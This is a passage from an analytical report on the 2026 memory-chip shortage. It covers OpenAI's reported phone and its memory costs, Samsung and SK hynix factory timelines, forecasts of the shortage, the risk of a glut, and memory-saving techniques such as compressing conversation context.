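The 2 gigabytes for the speaker is an assumption because no reliable specifications are public. Kuo expects the phone to use LPDDR6, a newer type of low-power memory that would probably cost more at first. At the estimated price, 16 gigabytes in each of 30 million phones would cost about $7.7 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Prices could be quite different by the time OpenAI places its orders.

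Even 30 million phones would need little memory compared with OpenAI's data center plans. At three terabytes per wafer, they would take 160,000 wafers over two years, or about 6,700 a month, while OpenAI's letters of intent mentioned up to 900,000 a month. However, the phones would compete for low-power DRAM with the CPUs in Nvidia's newest racks.

### Moving the work to a data center

Leaving the model out of the phone saves 8 gigabytes of memory, or $128 per device at the estimated price. It also fits Altman's view that scarce memory is most useful in the cloud. But the data center then needs HBM for every active user, and HBM takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as phone memory.

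Saving 8 gigabytes on each of 30 million phones would free about 80,000 wafers. If a tenth of the owners used the assistant at once, their 4-gigabyte contexts would need about 12,000 wafers of HBM. If all the owners used it at once, the contexts would need about 120,000. The HBM would need as many wafers as the phones saved if two thirds of the owners were active at once.

OpenAI would probably run a larger model in the data center, since better answers are a main reason to use one. With Llama 3.1 70B, a context of 32,000 tokens takes about 10.5 gigabytes. The data center would then need more wafers than the phones saved once about a quarter of the owners were active. Storing copies of the weights would lower that threshold further.

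People who ask only occasional questions would rarely reach these levels, but the kind of assistant Altman described, which constantly watches and listens, could. A sensible design would use a small model on the phone to detect when something needs attention and call the larger model only then. This would keep the data center's load low, but the phone would still need some of the extra memory.

Samsung could guarantee the device's memory supply, which may be worth more to OpenAI than a low price. A discount would be expensive for Samsung, as it is on memory for its own phones, because other customers would buy the same chips at full price. Chips already earn Samsung far more than phones do, so diverting memory to a new phone with uncertain sales would be hard to justify on price alone.

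### Samsung's response

Samsung's account of the Yongin meeting, as 박 reported it, did not mention a joint device.

Financial News printed no reply to the proposal from Samsung and treated Samsung's participation as an open question. In a companion article the same day, it reported that Samsung's presidents had handwritten messages after the meeting, pledging to carry out the company's AI transformation. That article's headline was about their own use of AI, not a device.

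By 23 November, *OpenAI's smartphone could challenge Samsung Galaxy phones* (Shaik, 2026) had described OpenAI's reported phone as a possible new competitor for Samsung.

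## November and December 2026: contracts, new factories and forecasts

No supply contract, investment or new data center agreement between OpenAI and Samsung, SK hynix or Micron had been reported by 5 December 2026. The memory makers were building new factories, most due to open in 2027 and 2028. Forecasts ranged from a marked improvement in supply in 2027 to a shortage lasting until 2030.

### The 2025 letters are still not an order

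Jie wrote on 2 November that the 900,000 wafers a month in OpenAI's 2025 letters of intent were "a production target, not a binding order". OpenAI was still discussing its Korean data centers with Samsung and SK on 10 November.

OpenAI may have a smaller agreement that nobody has announced. By late October, Samsung had signed ten long-term agreements and SK hynix fourteen, and neither published a full list of customers. Korean media reported that Samsung is supplying HBM4 for OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator. If so, someone has ordered it, though the buyer could be Broadcom rather than OpenAI.

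The full 900,000 wafers a month would cost far more than OpenAI could afford at 2026 prices. DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter. If they processed about 2.45 million wafers a month, each wafer brought in around $26,000. At that average, 900,000 wafers a month would cost about $280 billion a year, more than 20 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Even a tenth of the volume would cost $28 billion a year. Samsung and SK hynix had no need to press OpenAI for a commitment, because other customers were asking for more memory than the two companies could make.

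### Why a new factory takes years

Micron (2026) told investors in June that new factory sites are "large, complex, and time-consuming" projects. The company first needs land, permits, water and a lot of electricity. In 2019, SK hynix chose Yongin as the site for a group of factories, but it did not break ground on the first until February 2025.

The builders then put up the shell and fit out the clean room, which has very little vibration and filtered air, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Next, engineers install and adjust hundreds of machines, some of which the producer has to order a year or more ahead, and run test wafers. A DRAM wafer takes about three months to go through the line, and HBM needs more time for stacking and testing.

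Customers also test the chips before they buy in volume, which can take longer than manufacturing them. Samsung introduced a twelve-layer version of HBM3E in February 2024 and reportedly won Nvidia's approval only in September 2025.

The table gives a rough schedule for a producer that already has a site. The durations are assumptions, and some steps can overlap.

| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
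|---|---|---|
| Design, permits and ground preparation | 6 months | 6 months |
| Building and clean room | 20 months | 26 months |
| Equipment | 8 months | 34 months |
| First wafers | 3 months | 37 months |
| Customer approval and higher output | 6 months | 43 months |

On this schedule, a decision in January 2027 would bring large quantities of chips to market in August 2030. South Korea's policy chief said in 2025 that OpenAI wanted its 900,000 wafers in 2029 and that this would take about two new factories. To meet that date, Samsung and SK hynix would have had to commit to the factories by early 2026.

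High prices speed up factory construction only a little. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in the second half of 2027. A year later, after prices had risen about fivefold, it expected them in mid-2027. Micron held the groundbreaking ceremony in September 2022, so the project will have taken nearly five years, including the slump of 2023.

Buying an existing factory is faster than building one. In January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the smaller producer PSMC for $1.8 billion. The factory already had a clean room, and Micron expects to ship meaningful quantities from the site in mid-2027.

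### The main projects

Micron gave its current dates on its 30 September earnings call, which 鲍 reproduces. The Samsung and SK hynix dates below are from the companies' 2025 plans and may have changed.

| Producer and site | What it will make | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Cheongju (M15X) | DRAM, mainly for HBM | Clean room opened in October 2025 |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Early 2027 |
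| SK hynix, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | Building due in May 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho (first factory) | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek (P5) | Memory, including HBM | 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho (second factory) | DRAM | End of 2028 |
| Micron, Japan (expansion) | DRAM on newer processes | End of 2028 |
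| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2030 |

Most of these dates are for first output. Micron said production becomes meaningful only a few quarters later, so the first Idaho factory will add little before 2028. Producers seldom announce how many wafers a new site will process. A factory with 150,000 wafer starts a month, a plausible size for a large one, would add about 7% to the world's 2025 capacity.

SK hynix also planned to raise its investment in capacity to at least 40 trillion won in 2026, from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). It planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from gains on its stake in the flash maker Kioxia, so it could evidently afford to build more. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) attributes the slow growth in capacity partly to increasingly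 complex manufacturing.

New wafers won't necessarily become HBM, either. In October 2025, the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $8.70. By the following September it had reached $48, or $3 per gigabit, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). At Micron's ratio of 3 to 1, HBM would have to sell for $9 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer as DDR5, well above the average of $3.70 that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. Large customers may pay much less than $48 for DDR5, but even at half that price it would be the more profitable use of a wafer.

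### What CXMT could add

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could expand without waiting for the three large producers. It already makes DDR5 and low-power memory for phones. It has about 9% of DRAM revenue, so raising its output by a third would add very roughly 3% to world supply.

US export controls make that harder by limiting China's access to the equipment for advanced memory. CXMT cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that its larger competitors use for their finest circuits, and it was also well behind them in HBM.

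CXMT is an unlikely supplier for OpenAI, which sells to the US government. From December 2027, a 2022 US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT chips. OpenAI could still benefit, because Chinese phone and PC makers can use CXMT's memory, which leaves more of Samsung's and SK hynix's output for other buyers.

### When the shortage might end

Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, made the most optimistic forecast. It expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grew and demand shifted (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

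By contrast, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on 30 September that conditions would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). He could not say when supply would catch up with demand, even with the new clean rooms planned across the industry. In June, Micron had still expected industry supply to improve gradually in 2028. Supply can improve while the shortage gets worse if demand grows faster, and Micron reported that customers kept asking for more.

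| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell | 15 September | Gap narrows in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 |
| TrendForce | 30 September | Conventional DRAM contract prices rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter |
| Micron | 30 September | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, no date for balance |
| SK hynix | 28 October | Shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung | 29 October | Shortage through 2028 |
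| Team Group | 2 November | Worst until mid-2027, balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |

TrendForce's forecast covers only one quarter. Swain reports that TrendForce expected price increases to slow but the market to remain undersupplied. The forecast increase would bring contract prices at the end of the year to about six times their level in the third quarter of 2025.

Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, has to buy its chips from the large producers. Herbst reports that its chief executive, Gerry Chen, saw no sign of falling prices in 2027 and warned of a point where "even money can't buy goods". But Team Group was also profiting from the shortage, and its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

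The memory makers know more about their customers' plans than any outside analyst. But they also gain when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Their order books may also include the same demand twice, as Altman warned in November.

Small differences in expected growth explain much of the disagreement. Suppose customers want 20% more memory than producers can supply at the end of 2026, and supply then grows 25% a year, close to Micron's estimate for the industry's DRAM shipments in 2026. If demand grows 10% a year, supply catches up in the middle of 2028. If demand grows 20% a year, supply catches up in 2031, and if demand grows 25%, it never does. Nobody can forecast AI spending accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so any precise date for the end of the shortage deserves little confidence.

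### How a glut could start

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, has warned that every past memory boom ended when new factories began producing in volume. He expects the next factories to reach that point in late 2027 or 2028, according to Herbst. Several of the projects listed above start within about two years of one another. Their owners decided to build them when prices were high, much as producers did before earlier busts.

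A fall in AI spending could bring the turn sooner. Cloud companies might find that their AI services earn too little, or that they can't get enough electricity and buildings for the equipment they planned. Ganglani attributes the fall in SK hynix's share price to fears of both problems. Even after rising 10.9% on the day of the company's results, the shares were down by just over half from their mid-2026 peak. Investors were evidently much less confident about the coming years than SK hynix's management, which predicted a shortage until 2030.

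Orders for memory can drop much faster than its use, because customers have built up stocks. Suppose a cloud company uses 100 units a quarter and keeps another 100 in reserve. If it decides that a reserve of 50 is enough, it will order only 50 units in the next quarter, even though its data centers use as many as before. US cloud companies were adding to their reserves in mid-2026, so they could later cut orders in this way.

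OpenAI alone could contribute to a downturn, because so many other companies buy equipment on its behalf. But prices kept rising after OpenAI and Oracle dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026, so a cut by OpenAI would probably cause a glut only if it coincided with cuts elsewhere.

### Who would bear the loss

If demand and prices fell, customers with take-or-pay contracts would bear part of the loss. Suppose a customer has agreed to buy 100 units for at least $2 each, but the market price falls to $1 and it needs only 60. It pays $200 and resells the other 40 units for $40, for a net cost of $160. A competitor without a contract pays $60 for 60 units.

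A customer that broke its contract would lose its deposit, according to Fortune. At the end of September, Micron held $32 billion in cash deposits and other financial commitments against about $150 billion in contracted future sales. If every customer broke its contract, these guarantees would cover roughly a fifth of those sales, and Micron would have to sue for the rest or accept new terms. It might well prefer to renegotiate with a customer it hoped to keep.

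Micron would also lose on memory sold outside these contracts, which cover just over 35% of its expected revenue through 2030. About three quarters of that contracted revenue has an agreed pricing framework, usually with a floor and a ceiling, so only around a quarter of total expected revenue has much protection against falling prices.

OpenAI would owe Samsung and SK hynix nothing under its letters of intent, but it could still owe rent to the cloud companies that had bought equipment for it. A Vera Rubin rack contains 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM, worth about $860,000 at $16 per gigabyte. If that price halved, a company that built later would save about $430,000 per rack and could charge less for its computers.

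South Korea would also suffer. Its central bank estimated in October that exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had previously forecast if large US technology companies curbed their spending. PC and phone buyers, however, would get cheaper memory.

### Paying earlier

A buyer that wants more memory can offer a deposit, but this is expensive for a company that depends on investors. If OpenAI's investors expect a return of 15% a year, a $1 billion deposit costs the company the equivalent of $150 million for each year the producer holds it.

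It would also buy little memory in the near term. Micron had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by the end of September and was mostly negotiating supply for 2028. Contracts don't always guarantee delivery, either. Chen said Team Group had contracts but could not get enough memory under them, so it bought the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more.

Paying for a factory would be a larger commitment. SK hynix planned to spend more than 20 trillion won, about $15 billion, on its M15X factory over the long term, which is more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The Korean producers have plenty of cash but worry about being left with an empty factory, so a customer could instead offer to cover that loss. OpenAI would then take on the risk it avoided in the letters of intent, for memory that would probably arrive around 2030.

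### Needing less memory

Some buyers have economized by putting less memory in each machine. Since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have switched some servers from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones, according to TrendForce figures in Swain. That works for programs that leave memory unused, but others will run more slowly.

An accelerator can also work without HBM. Cerebras, a US chip company, makes a processor the size of a whole wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM built in. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 70B would need four of these processors, before counting the memory needed for conversations. Because this approach replaces scarce memory with much more processor silicon, it makes most sense where customers will pay for very fast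 answers.

Operators can also move the stored context of idle conversations to flash drives. A fast drive reads about 14 gigabytes per second, so the 33-gigabyte context of a novel-length conversation would take about 2.4 seconds to read back. That is acceptable when a user returns after a break, but far too slow to repeat for every token. Micron cited this use as one reason for growing demand for its data center drives. Its quarterly revenue from those drives rose more than tenfold in a year to nearly $10 billion. Flash is also scarce, and TrendForce expected its contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

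Compression lets more active conversations fit in the same HBM. Models usually store each number in the context with 16 bits. TurboQuant, a method that Google researchers presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, rotates each key and value at random to spread the information evenly across its numbers, then rounds each number to one of a few levels. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 both with the full 16 bits and with an average of 3.5 bits. It scored 49.44 with 2.5 bits.

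If compression to 3.5 bits worked equally well on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 7 gigabytes instead of 33. A Rubin accelerator that also holds the weights could then fit 20 such conversations instead of four. An operator that already stores context in 8 bits could fit a little over twice as many as before. Introducing compression is much quicker than building a factory, but it may not reduce OpenAI's purchases, because as long as OpenAI is turning away subscribers, it can use the freed memory to serve more of them.
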